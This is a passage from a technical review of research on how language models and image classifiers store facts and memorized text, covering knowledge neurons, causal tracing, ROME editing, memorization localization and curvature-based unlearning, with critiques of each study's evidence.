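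The suppression result is also weaker evidence than it seems. As the formula is written, the exact integral equals $P_x(\bar w)-P_x(0)$, the amount by which the answer's probability falls when the neuron is set to zero (0.88 minus 0.12 in the example). The method therefore picks neurons whose zeroing lowers the answer's probability, which is the same effect the experiment then measures. The reported percentages are also relative, so a fall of 29% takes a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35, which may well leave the correct answer as the most likely one.

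Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on new text, using web passages that named both items of a fact, with the answer masked. The activation of the fact's neurons averaged 0.485 on these passages, compared with 0.019 on passages that named only the first item and −0.018 on random ones. The passages with the strongest activation stated the fact ("Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland"), while those with the weakest merely mentioned Dublin and Ireland together. This supports a link between the neurons and the relation, at least as it appears in text.

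### Changing and erasing facts in BERT

Two small case studies tried to use the neurons for editing. In the first, the researchers picked ten facts per relation and tried to replace the answer $t$ with a wrong answer $t'$ of the same type. They used only neurons that fewer than 10% of the relation's other facts shared, and changed each neuron's output weights by

$$v\leftarrow v-e_t+8\,e_{t'},$$

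where $e_t$ and $e_{t'}$ are the vectors that represent the two words in the model. BERT's answer changed for 48.5% of the facts, and the new answer came out on top for 34.4%. The same edit to randomly chosen neurons gave 4.7% and 0%. Dai and colleagues report little damage to other facts. Still, about two thirds of the edits failed.

The second study is closer to unlearning. For each of four relations that often involve private information, the researchers took the 20 neurons that appeared most often across the relation's facts and set their output weights to zero. They measured the effect in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 28 means the correct answer typically has a probability of 1 in 28.

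| Relation erased | Its perplexity, before and after | Other relations, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Place of birth | 1450 → 2996 | 120.3 → 121.6 |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 143.6 → 149.5 |
| Occupation | 2279 → 5202 | 120.1 → 125.3 |
| Work location | 58.0 → 140.0 | 138.0 → 151.9 |

The side effects were modest, at most about 10% (for work location), but so was the erasure. For citizenship, the typical probability of the correct answer fell from about 3.6% to 2.6%. For place of birth and occupation, it started below 0.1%, so there was little to erase. Zeroing the output weights of those 20 neurons would be true erasure if they held all the information, as in the two-neuron example with the gate, but these results indicate that much of it was elsewhere. The study also targeted whole relations and did not test whether retraining could recover the answers.

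### Causal tracing and ROME

Other researchers looked for facts in generative models and found them at a different depth. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters that predicts text from left to right. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record every internal state.
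2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model mostly loses the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one clean state, at one token and one layer.

The indirect effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. If restoring one state brings the answer back, that state must carry enough, or nearly enough, information to produce it.

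Across 1,000 facts, the noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoration helped in the last layers at the end of the prompt, where the answer has to appear, and in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Restoring a single state at that token (at layer 15) recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Feed-forward outputs there contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall facts about the subject while the model processes its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

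The feed-forward figure comes from restoring ten consecutive layers at once. Restoring the output of any one feed-forward layer usually had almost no effect, which the researchers take as a sign that information builds up across layers. So causal tracing points to a range of layers at one token rather than to a few neurons.

Much of the conflict with Dai and colleagues' top-layer finding may arise because the two groups examined different token positions. The BERT study scored neurons only at the blank, where the model produces the answer, so it could not have found anything at the subject's name. The models also differ in type and depth. When Meng and colleagues tried integrated gradients on GPT-2 XL, they found the method very sensitive to local features and uninformative about the larger flow of information.

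To test whether the middle layers hold facts in their weights, they built an editor called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the matrix $W$ that holds a feed-forward block's output weights as a memory in which a whole pattern of activations serves as the key. The matrix already maps many keys $K$ to values $V$, approximately. ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that keeps these old pairs as intact as possible but maps a chosen key $k_*$ exactly to a new value $v_*$:

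$$\min_{\hat W}\ \lVert \hat W K-V\rVert\ \text{ subject to }\ \hat W k_*=v_*$$

The solution is

$$\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top},\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

with $C=KK^{\top}$, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text. In the simplest case, where $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_*$ has length 1, the formula shrinks to $\hat W=W+(v_*-Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}$. An input equal to $k_*$ now gives $v_*$, an input at right angles to it gives what it gave before, and an input that partly resembles it shifts in proportion.

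ROME computes the key by averaging the block's activations at the last token of the subject's name across 50 random contexts. It then searches for the value vector that makes the model most likely to state the new fact, with a penalty for changing the model's general description of the subject.

Meng and colleagues then inserted false facts one at a time. They checked how often the model preferred the false answer to the true one, whether this held for rephrased prompts, and whether the true answer survived for similar subjects. These are the percentages for GPT-2 XL:

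| Method | False answer preferred | Also when rephrased | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Editing facts through knowledge neurons worked barely better than making no edit. ROME worked best when it targeted middle layers at the last token of the subject, which fits the tracing results.

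The ROME experiment shows only that a middle layer can hold a new association strongly enough to determine the output, not that the model kept the original fact there. The original association could be stored in several layers and be overridden by the new one. Meng and colleagues themselves conjecture that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layers with the largest tracing effects are often not the best ones to edit. Later editing methods, including AlphaEdit, keep ROME's assumptions about storage, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) notes. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), the rank-one form of ROME's update can reveal which layer someone has changed, a drawback if the purpose was to remove something without trace.

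### Grammar neurons and one-way edits

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) most thoroughly criticized both methods in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They first ran Dai and colleagues' procedure on grammar. Using 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", they searched BERT for neurons that control whether a determiner is singular or plural. The same neuron turned up for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those". Setting it to zero also lowered the probability of "two", "both" and "several", which the search had not used.

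The grammar neurons were about as concentrated as the fact neurons and lay in the same top layers, which removes one argument for a special store of facts near the output. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which usually goes with plural nouns but can also go with singular ones, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, and that the grammatical rule is our description of the result.

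They also measured how often the model's choice changed, rather than how far the probabilities moved. Suppressing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between the correct and the incorrect word. For facts in two larger models, they cite an earlier evaluation in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. Suppressing the grammar neurons had a weaker effect in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 than in GPT-2, which they attribute to each neuron mattering less when a model has more of them.

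Causal tracing held up somewhat better. Niu and colleagues reproduced the average pattern for facts, in which feed-forward layers have their strongest effects early and attention late, but many individual facts didn't show it. For subject-verb agreement the order was reversed, with attention effects peaking around layer 25 and feed-forward effects around layers 30 to 35.

In their last experiments, Niu and colleagues checked whether ROME's edits carry over to related statements, as a change of knowledge should. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that changed the answer for whom to see about a toothache to a lawyer, the answer for "tooth pain" was still a dentist. In larger tests on GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, ROME made the requested change in at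 least 96% of cases, but the success rates for reversed statements and synonyms were much lower. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and that it is a mistake to call these "knowledge".

The ROME paper had already described its edits as directional, which concedes part of this objection: "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and its reverse need two separate changes. One could also reply that a one-way association is still stored somewhere, whatever we call it. For verbatim text, the objection may even support storage in feed-forward layers. A memorized paragraph is a one-way pattern of tokens, and nobody expects it to survive having its words replaced by synonyms. If feed-forward layers hold patterns of expression, they are a plausible place for such text. The low rate of overturned choices still applies to verbatim text, though, and is the more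 serious problem for anyone who wants to remove a passage by switching off a few neurons.

### Knowledge neurons in 2025 and 2026

The scoring method is still used, mostly to steer models. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) uses it to find neurons associated with knowledge about social bias and strengthens them to make a model less biased. *ACE* (2025) uses neuron-level attribution to edit facts that a model needs as intermediate steps, such as the country of a person's birthplace. Strengthening neurons can work even if they hold only part of the relevant knowledge, so success in these applications is weak evidence about how knowledge is stored.

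Recent tests have given the original claim less support. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) applied the method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). He took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons appeared in the lists for at least 16 of the prompts, whether the answer was a city, a planet or a chemical symbol. Setting each prompt's top 20 to zero raised the probability of the correct answer by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh's explanation is that these neurons push the output towards common words such as "the" and don't store the facts, which arrive from earlier layers through attention.

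The test is small and covers one layer of one old model. That layer is the furthest from the middle layers that causal tracing identifies. The result also differs from those in BERT, where facts with different relations shared almost no neurons, though Balogh leaves open whether BERT's neurons store anything. Still, the test shows that a neuron can have a high attribution score for a fact without storing it.

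In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied larger and newer models, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They asked which layers have to process a name before the model can supply a fact about it. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the state at "Angela Merkel" and still get "German". Below that layer, they replaced as many of the states as possible with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". The layers they couldn't bypass in this way form a minimal path. In the paper's example, the search jumps straight to layer 4 and from there to layer 8.

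For most facts, the path included more than one layer and skipped others in between. Most facts also had at least one longer, deeper alternative path that was sufficient when the usual one wasn't available. Hochman and colleagues suggest that this is why editing can succeed outside the place that localization methods identify, since an edit only has to interrupt some necessary step.

A score that changes one neuron at a time underrates neurons that back each other up. Suppose that two neurons with activations $a=b=1$ each push strongly towards the correct answer, so that its probability is $1/(1+e^{-z})$ with $z=6a+6b-3$. The probability is 0.9999 with both neurons active, 0.95 with either one switched off, and 0.05 with both switched off. Each neuron therefore scores only 0.05, although the two together are responsible for nearly all of the answer's probability. A third neuron with a modest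 effect and no backup would rank above them.

### From one word to a passage

The tests on BERT required it to fill one blank with one word, given context on both sides. Reproducing a passage means getting fifty or more tokens right in a row, and the model's internal state changes after every token. The BERT results don't show whether the neurons that help with the third token also help with the thirtieth. If each token had its own four neurons, a fifty-token passage would involve about 200, and many of them would probably also serve other text.

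Attribution can cover longer answers. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the summed log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. For a memorized passage, however, this sum mixes the few tokens that the model could only have memorized with the many that can be guessed from the grammar. A neuron that slightly raises the probability of every "the" may therefore score higher than one that supplies a single rare name.

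The paraphrase filter is harder to apply to verbatim memorization. It separates neurons for the fact from neurons for the wording on the assumption that the wording is noise, but in verbatim memorization the wording is the target. No paraphrase should produce the same fifty tokens, so the filter either has no paraphrases to compare or discards the neurons that store the wording. Causal tracing has a similar difficulty because it needs a subject to corrupt, and a paragraph from a licence or a novel often has no single name on which the rest depends.

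Effect sizes also have to be interpreted differently for a passage than for a single fact. Take again the model that gives every correct token a probability of 0.9, and suppose that suppressing some neurons lowers each probability by 29%, the average that Dai and colleagues found for facts, to about 0.64. The chance of producing all fifty tokens by random sampling falls from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 5 billion, which looks like complete forgetting. But greedy decoding still reproduces the passage without error, because no competing token can have a probability above about 0.36.

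## Studies of memorized passages in finished models

Most studies of whole passages start from a finished model with public training data. Researchers check which training passages the model can reproduce, then look for internal differences between those passages and the ones it can't. This takes little compute because they don't have to train a model, and it lets them study text that the model memorized in ordinary training.

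In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied memorization in GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. They took 13,450 passages of 100 tokens from the Pile, after filtering out most licence texts and passages made up largely of repeated tokens. Given the first 50 tokens, the model reproduced the other 50 exactly for 442 passages. The non-memorized group consisted of another 12,422 passages, for which the model got at most 10 tokens right before its first error. The memorized passages include newsletter sign-up forms, a Major League Baseball trademark notice and fragments of web-page code.

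### Which words of the prompt matter

Stoehr and colleagues replaced one prompt token at a time with a random token and counted how many tokens of the continuation still matched before the first error. In one case, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, shortened the match by 45 tokens. On average, the last tokens of the prompt mattered most, and memorized passages were harder to disturb than non-memorized ones. When a change diverted the model, the model usually continued in valid English or code.

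Because the count stops at the first error, it can make the damage look worse than it is. In one of the paper's examples, the model should have continued with "three actions in your inbox every week". After the change, it wrote "03 in your inbox every week" and then recited the next sentences of the original exactly. The count is zero tokens, although nearly all of the text is there. A large drop in the count shows that the model left the original wording at some point, but it may still be able to produce the rest.

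### Gradients in the lower layers

To look for the weights involved, Stoehr and colleagues computed the gradient of the loss on the last 50 tokens, for 50 memorized and 50 non-memorized passages. They scored each component of each layer by its largest absolute gradient. Non-memorized passages had larger gradients overall, which is no surprise, since the model gives them lower probability. The distribution over layers was more interesting. For memorized passages the gradients were concentrated in the lower layers, in attention and feed-forward blocks alike, and for non-memorized passages in the higher ones. (One figure caption in the paper reads like the reverse, but the abstract, the main text and the conclusion agree on this pattern.)

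A large gradient means that a small change to a weight would change the loss a lot. The weight need not hold any of the passage. The researchers therefore trained the model to forget the passages, using a contrastive objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\; -L(\theta;x^{M})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid x^{N}),\,P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x^{N})\big)$$

Here $x^M$ is a memorized passage, $x^N$ a batch of non-memorized ones, and $\theta_0$ the original weights. The first term raises the loss on the memorized passage, as gradient ascent does. The second term, the KL divergence, is zero when the model's predictions for the other passages match the original model's, and grows as they diverge.

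The researchers ran ten training steps in three ways: changing all the weights, only the 0.1% with the largest gradients, or a random 0.1%. Changing the 0.1% with the largest gradients removed the most memorized text and disturbed the other passages least. Changing a random 0.1% did not work at all. In a model of this size, 0.1% is at most 125,000 weights, so changing a small set is enough to disrupt the recitation. The researchers also tried to overwrite each memorized continuation with the altered one from the prompt experiment. This was harder than unlearning, and both procedures somewhat affected the non-memorized passages.

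The comparison with random weights is partly circular, like the suppression test for knowledge neurons, because the weights with the largest gradients are the ones that raise the loss fastest. As the formula is written, the second term of the objective has zero gradient at the start, when the old and new predictions are identical, so the non-memorized passages don't affect which weights are selected. Some of the selected weights may matter for all text. A fairer control would be an equal number of weights with large gradients on ordinary text. Still, training only the selected weights did less damage to the other passages than training all of them, which is some evidence that memorized and other passages depend on partly separate weights. The experiment did not test whether the text could be recovered, and Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) later recovered more of the text after this kind of sparse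 fine-tuning by varying the prompts.

### A head that attends to rare words

The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 (counting from zero, so the third head of the second layer) stood out in the gradient scores. A value matrix determines what information a head carries over from the tokens it attends to. When the model generates the first new token, this head attends mostly to distinctive words in the prompt, such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while most other heads in the layer attend more to punctuation and common words. Its attention to a token had a correlation of −0.97 with the token's frequency in the corpus. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may form a signature from a passage's rare words and use it to look up the rest.

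That would explain why changing one word can disrupt a recitation. But the correlation was measured across the whole corpus, and only about 3% of those passages were memorized, so the head evidently attends more to rare words in any text. The paper doesn't report switching the head off, and activation patching pointed to other components. Even if the hypothesis is right, the head only collects the cue, and the passage is stored elsewhere. Disabling the head would remove the cue for every text that relies on rare words.

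### How an idiom emerges, layer by layer

Gradients don't show at what point the remembered word appears. Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, followed the last word of an idiom through the layers of GPT-2 and BERT. They wanted idioms whose endings are hard to guess without knowing the phrase, such as "make a mountain out of a molehill", so they excluded short idioms, those that other models could complete from part of the prompt, and those like "boys will be boys", where the prompt makes the answer obvious. They counted an idiom as memorized if the model completed it correctly, and GPT-2 Medium completed 364 of the remaining 814.

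Haviv and colleagues converted the state after each layer into next-token probabilities as if it were the final one, much as Geva and colleagues had done with the output vectors of single neurons. For memorized idioms, the predicted word emerged in two phases, which they call candidate promotion and confidence boosting. In GPT-2 Large, the word started around rank 3,000 in the vocabulary and climbed close to the top by layer 20, while its probability stayed below 0.1. Its probability then rose steeply. The final probability was above 0.6 in all four models, compared with about 0.2 for idioms the model got wrong and for ordinary Wikipedia text, where the two phases were much less distinct. They attribute the first phase to early layers, although layer 20 is more than halfway through GPT-2 Large's 36 layers.

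They then set feed-forward neurons to zero in up to three neighbouring layers of GPT-2 Medium, using 100 memorized idioms. In each layer they zeroed either the ten most influential neurons or all the others. Zeroing all the others often changed the predicted word in the lowest layers, but the effect fell steeply over the first ten layers. In the upper layers, doing so rarely changed the word and mainly lowered its probability. Zeroing the top ten had a comparable effect only in the first layer. So the idioms depend on many neurons in the lower layers, and a search for a handful of neurons that store them would probably fail.

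Haviv and colleagues infer that the model both stores and retrieves the information in its early layers. The intervention supports only the claim about retrieval, because every later computation depends on the early layers, and the experiment had no comparison with ordinary text to show how much of the damage was specific to memory. The two-phase pattern also appeared for 786 facts that GPT-2 Medium could complete. In behavioural tests of newer models, *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025) found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-v3 understood idioms somewhat better when they had memorized them.

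### Switching off attention in the upper layers

Other evidence points to the top of the network. Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, disabled attention in one layer at a time. They made each token position attend only to itself, so the layer could no longer bring in information from earlier tokens, but its feed-forward block worked as usual. Setting the attention output to zero would have made the models produce gibberish.

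Menta and colleagues tested six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters, using 15,000 memorized samples for each family. In the 24-layer GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters, bypassing attention in a layer from the last quarter of the network sharply reduced verbatim recall and hardly affected general benchmarks. Bypassing it in an early layer also stopped the recall, but made the output incoherent and reduced benchmark scores to chance. The Pythia models showed the same pattern, although recall fell less in the larger ones. The researchers conclude that attention in the deeper layers is primarily responsible for memorization.

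They support this with a theorem about how far a bypass can move the model's internal state. If bypassing layer $L$ changes the state by $D^L$, the change one layer later is at most

$$(1+\lVert W^{L+1}\rVert)(1+\alpha^{L+1})\,\lVert D^L\rVert,$$

where $W^{L+1}$ is a linear approximation of the next feed-forward block and $\alpha^{L+1}$ the attention that the last token pays to itself. Both factors are at least 1, so the bound grows with every layer above the bypass. This helps to explain why it is risky to tamper with early layers. It says nothing specific about memorized text, because the same bound applies to any input.

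The experiments have a similar weakness. A passage counts as memorized only if every token is correct, whereas a benchmark question usually depends on a single choice. Suppose bypassing a layer leaves the model with a 98% chance of getting each token right. Only $0.98^{50}\approx 36\%$ of fifty-token passages would then be reproduced in full, while benchmark scores would barely move. Recitation would therefore fall more than benchmark scores even if the layer had no special connection with memory. The share of correct tokens also fell, but after one wrong token a model may continue with a different sentence, so that later tokens no longer match. To rule out these effects, the researchers would have needed to test equally long texts that the model completes correctly without having memorized them.

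### Guessed and recalled passages

Dentan and colleagues argue that low and high layers serve different kinds of memorized text, the guessed and recalled passages that their small networks could distinguish. A passage counts as guessed if it follows a simple template or overlaps heavily with its prompt. Their example is a series of drawing commands with rising numbers, which occurred only twice in the training data. Their example of a recalled passage comes from a news article about the Germanwings pilot and has 783 duplicates.

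Dentan and colleagues located the two kinds by tracing these small networks' decisions back to the attention weights that had favoured the correct class over the others. In the 36-layer Pythia 12B, guessed passages were most recognizable around layer 6, where tokens of the continuation attend to matching parts of the prompt. Recalled passages were most recognizable in the last layers, from layer 31 on, where each token attends to the few tokens just before it. Non-memorized text was most recognizable in the middle layers. Dentan and colleagues link the recalled passages to causal tests by Huang, Yang and Potts, in which cues in the prompt determined only some tokens and the model produced the rest using its ordinary language ability.

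On this account, Stoehr and colleagues traced memorization to low layers because the model was guessing most of their passages rather than recalling them. Dentan and colleagues examined their dataset and classified 54% of it as code, whose strict syntax makes much of a continuation predictable. Menta and colleagues, by contrast, disrupted the upper layers' short-range links, which the model needs to recall passages.

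That probably explains part of the disagreement, but it doesn't fit the results for idioms. A model can't copy "molehill" from the prompt, and Haviv and colleagues had removed the idioms that were easy to guess, yet the lower layers still mattered most for choosing the word. The evidence is also indirect, because a small network learns to use whatever distinguishes one class from another, and the language model may not need that feature to produce the text. The analysis covers only one model family.

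### Storing, retrieving and emitting

The findings about low and high layers can both be right, even for the same passage, because recall takes several steps that can happen in different layers. The model has to detect the cue in the prompt, use it to retrieve what it has stored, and then make the retrieved token more probable than the alternatives.

Suppose that only two next tokens are possible and the correct one has probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$, with

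$$z=g\cdot s\cdot c.$$

Let $c$ be the strength of the cue that the lower layers detect, $s$ the stored preference for the correct token, and $g$ the factor by which the upper layers amplify that preference. The passage is stored in $s$ alone. If $c=1$, $s=1$ and $g=4$, the correct token has a probability of 0.98.

Each study would find something different in this model. Haviv and colleagues' readout, taken before the amplification, would give the correct token a probability of 0.73, so it would already be the leading candidate and the upper layers would only raise the confidence. The gradient of $z$ is 4 with respect to $c$ and $s$ but only 1 with respect to $g$, so Stoehr and colleagues' method would point to the lower part of the model. Menta and colleagues could set $g$ to zero, which would reduce the probability to 0.5 and make the upper layers look responsible.

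Unlearning has to change $s$ to erase the token. Setting $g$ or $c$ to zero only suppresses it, like closing the gate in the earlier two-neuron example. Switching off attention in an upper layer is therefore suppression, unless someone shows that the stored information is in that layer. This example shows only that the results are compatible, and real models may well spread all three steps over many layers.

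### What loss curvature separates

Researchers can look for directions in weight space instead of layers or heads. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across many weights at once. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted directions by the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. At a low point of the loss, a small step raises the loss sharply in a direction of high curvature but barely changes it in a flat one.

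Earlier work found that the loss on a single memorized example is sharply curved, since a small disturbance is enough to spoil exact recall. Merullo and colleagues point out that the pattern reverses when curvature is averaged over many texts. For example, 1,000 passages might each have a curvature of 100 in a direction of their own, zero in the other passages' directions, and 1 in a shared direction used for grammar. The average curvature is then 1 in the grammar direction but only $100/1000=0.1$ in each passage's own direction, so low average curvature marks directions that few texts need.

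Computing every second derivative is impossible for a large model, so the researchers used an approximation called K-FAC. For each weight matrix $W$ they ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the activations $a$ going in and the gradients $b$ at the output. From these they formed two average matrices:

$$A=\mathbb{E}[aa^{\top}],\qquad G=\mathbb{E}[bb^{\top}]$$

The eigenvectors $q_j$ of $A$ are typical input patterns, and its eigenvalues $\mu_j$ measure how strongly they occur. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ are output patterns, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ measure how sensitive the loss is to them. Each pair of patterns defines one component of $W$, with strength $C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wq_j$ and estimated curvature $\lambda_i\mu_j$. The method keeps the components with the highest curvature until they make up a chosen share of the total curvature, sets the rest to zero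 and rebuilds the matrix.

For example, if $\lambda=(4,1)$ and $\mu=(3,1)$, the four curvatures are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. The first makes up 60% of the total, so a 60% threshold removes the other three components. Merullo and colleagues used that threshold on two of the three feed-forward matrices in layers 23 to 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer model with open training data. The procedure doesn't require a list of passages to forget, although they did use memorized passages to choose the layers.

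They compared it with BalancedSubnet, which uses a forget set and a retain set to learn which individual weights to switch off. All figures except perplexity are percentages:

| | Original model | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| Perplexity on other text | 19.0 | 22.8 | 23.6 |
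| Logic (Boolean expressions) | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Trivia questions with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Trivia questions from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| School mathematics problems | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |

The curvature edit nearly eliminated recitation and left logical reasoning intact, but it damaged factual recall and especially arithmetic. In one problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts declined most. Accuracy in naming companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the original model, while accuracy in naming countries' largest cities changed little.

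The method separates what the model uses for many texts from what it uses for only a few, and the second group includes more than memorized paragraphs. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model has memorized its sums or calculates them with precise machinery that it uses for little other text. As one would expect, frequently repeated text can survive the edit. For example, the edited model still continued the opening of the United States Constitution correctly.

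This makes the edit useful for reducing recitation in general but unsuitable for removing one chosen passage. Merullo and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method also suppressed quotations nobody had targeted, but for precise unlearning that would be a fault. BalancedSubnet comes closer to precise unlearning because it left 60% of the quotations in place and did far less harm to facts and arithmetic. However, after BalancedSubnet was applied, the model often responded to memorized prompts by only repeating the word "measure", so anyone could tell that something had been removed.

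It is also unclear how much the curvature information contributes. A simpler edit, which drops the weakest components of the weight matrices without using any data, reduced recitation to 3.0% for training passages and 17.5% for quotations, almost the same rates as the curvature edit. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the curvature edit had a clearer advantage on quotations, reducing recitation to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for the simpler edit.

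These results do not show that the memorized text was erased. When the researchers shifted where the prompts started, the average length of exactly matching text after the curvature edit rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They do not claim to have fully removed the memories, and they expect further training to bring some of the text back.

### The missing comparison

All of these studies compare memorized passages with different, non-memorized passages in the same model. The memorized ones tend to have more copies in the training data, follow stricter formats and contain more predictable words. Any of these differences, rather than memorization itself, could produce the patterns in gradients, attention or curvature. Stoehr and colleagues filtered out much of the boilerplate, but their memorized examples still include sign-up forms and trademark notices.

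Feldman's definition of memorization depends on how a model would behave if it had never seen the passage, and nobody has a record of that for these models. A model that had never seen the baseball notice might still complete part of it from other trademark notices, and might use the same low-layer weights to do so. In that case, changing those weights would remove too much. Stoehr and colleagues state that they did not compare the model's behaviour on text from inside and outside its training data.

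Measurements in a finished model can mislead, as recent work on image generators shows. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that curvature could show when a model as a whole had begun to memorize, but not how many copies of a particular image the training data contained. For individual images, the paper instead uses the change in loss when the image is left out of training. It measures curvature with respect to the image rather than the weights, so the result doesn't contradict Merullo and colleagues, but it is a reason to be cautious about using curvature to judge a single passage.

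## Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Researchers can get a fairer comparison by giving wrong labels to randomly chosen examples in a classification dataset. These labels can't be predicted from the other examples, so a model that reproduces one after training must have memorized it. Because the examples are chosen at random, the memorized ones are no more repetitive or formulaic than the rest.

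Wrong labels also let researchers apply Feldman's definition of memorization approximately, without the extra training runs it normally requires. If a network has learned to call a certain cat "dog", it is fairly safe to assume that a model trained without that example would usually answer "cat". After successful unlearning, the network should therefore answer "cat" too.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) was an early study of memorization that trained networks to fit random data instead of defining memorization formally. Most later studies used images, and many examined which layers do the memorizing.

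### Early layers generalize, late layers memorize

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured how many layers it takes for a network's classification of an image to settle. After each layer, they found the 30 training images whose internal states were most similar to the image's and took the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this label matches the network's final answer at every layer. If the labels after layers 1 to 6 are cat, dog, cat, dog, dog, dog and the final answer is "dog", the prediction depth is 4.

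They then randomized 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In the lower layers, the votes tended to place a mislabelled image in its true class. In the higher layers, they switched to the wrong label. During training, too, the network first assigned these images to their true classes and only later learned the wrong labels.

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, found a sharper division between early and late layers. They measured how easily a flat boundary could separate the classes at each layer of an image classifier. After memorization, the early layers still grouped mislabelled images by their true class, and grouping by wrong label appeared abruptly in the last few layers. They then rewound the last convolutional layer to its weights from earlier in training,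 leaving the three layers above it unchanged. On new images, the resulting network reached more than 90% of the accuracy of the best version from the training run.

These studies support Baldock and colleagues' summary that "early layers generalize while later layers memorize". They show where the wrong label becomes visible and where an intervention can stop it, but the network may store it somewhere else. In the earlier example with a cue, a stored preference and an amplifier, resetting the amplifier would also stop the wrong label without changing the stored preference.

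Stephenson and colleagues also explain why generalization should come first in time. For the weight $w_{\alpha\beta}$ that connects feature $\beta$ to class $\alpha$ in the last layer, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels is

$$-\big\langle P_L(\alpha\mid x)\,\big(\phi_\beta(x)-\bar\phi_\beta\big)\big\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over the dataset, $P_L(\alpha\mid x)$ is 1 if the label of $x$ is $\alpha$ and 0 otherwise, $\phi_\beta(x)$ is the feature's activation and $\bar\phi_\beta$ its average. Suppose a feature responds to fur, with an average activation of 0.5 over all images and 0.9 over cats. Each correctly labelled cat then contributes about 0.4 in the same direction. Images that carry the label "cat" by chance are a mixture of all classes, so their deviations from 0.5 roughly cancel. Near the start of training, the correct labels therefore do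 nearly all the teaching.

This order isn't universal. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learning modular arithmetic fitted the wrong answers before the correct ones when every update used the whole training set. The paper attributes this to a larger training signal from each wrong example. The cancellation argument also depends on examples of a class sharing simple features from the start, and modular arithmetic probably has few such features.

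### A few neurons in many layers

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, challenged the claim about late layers. They gave wrong labels to 10% of the images in three datasets and trained two sizes of a convolutional network and a small vision transformer. The networks had learned few of the wrong labels by the 30th pass through the data. Yet when the researchers reset the final layers, one at a time, to an earlier state, the trained networks still gave most of the wrong labels. The layers that mattered most differed between architectures. This may explain why Stephenson and colleagues got a different result from the same kind of intervention on another network and dataset.

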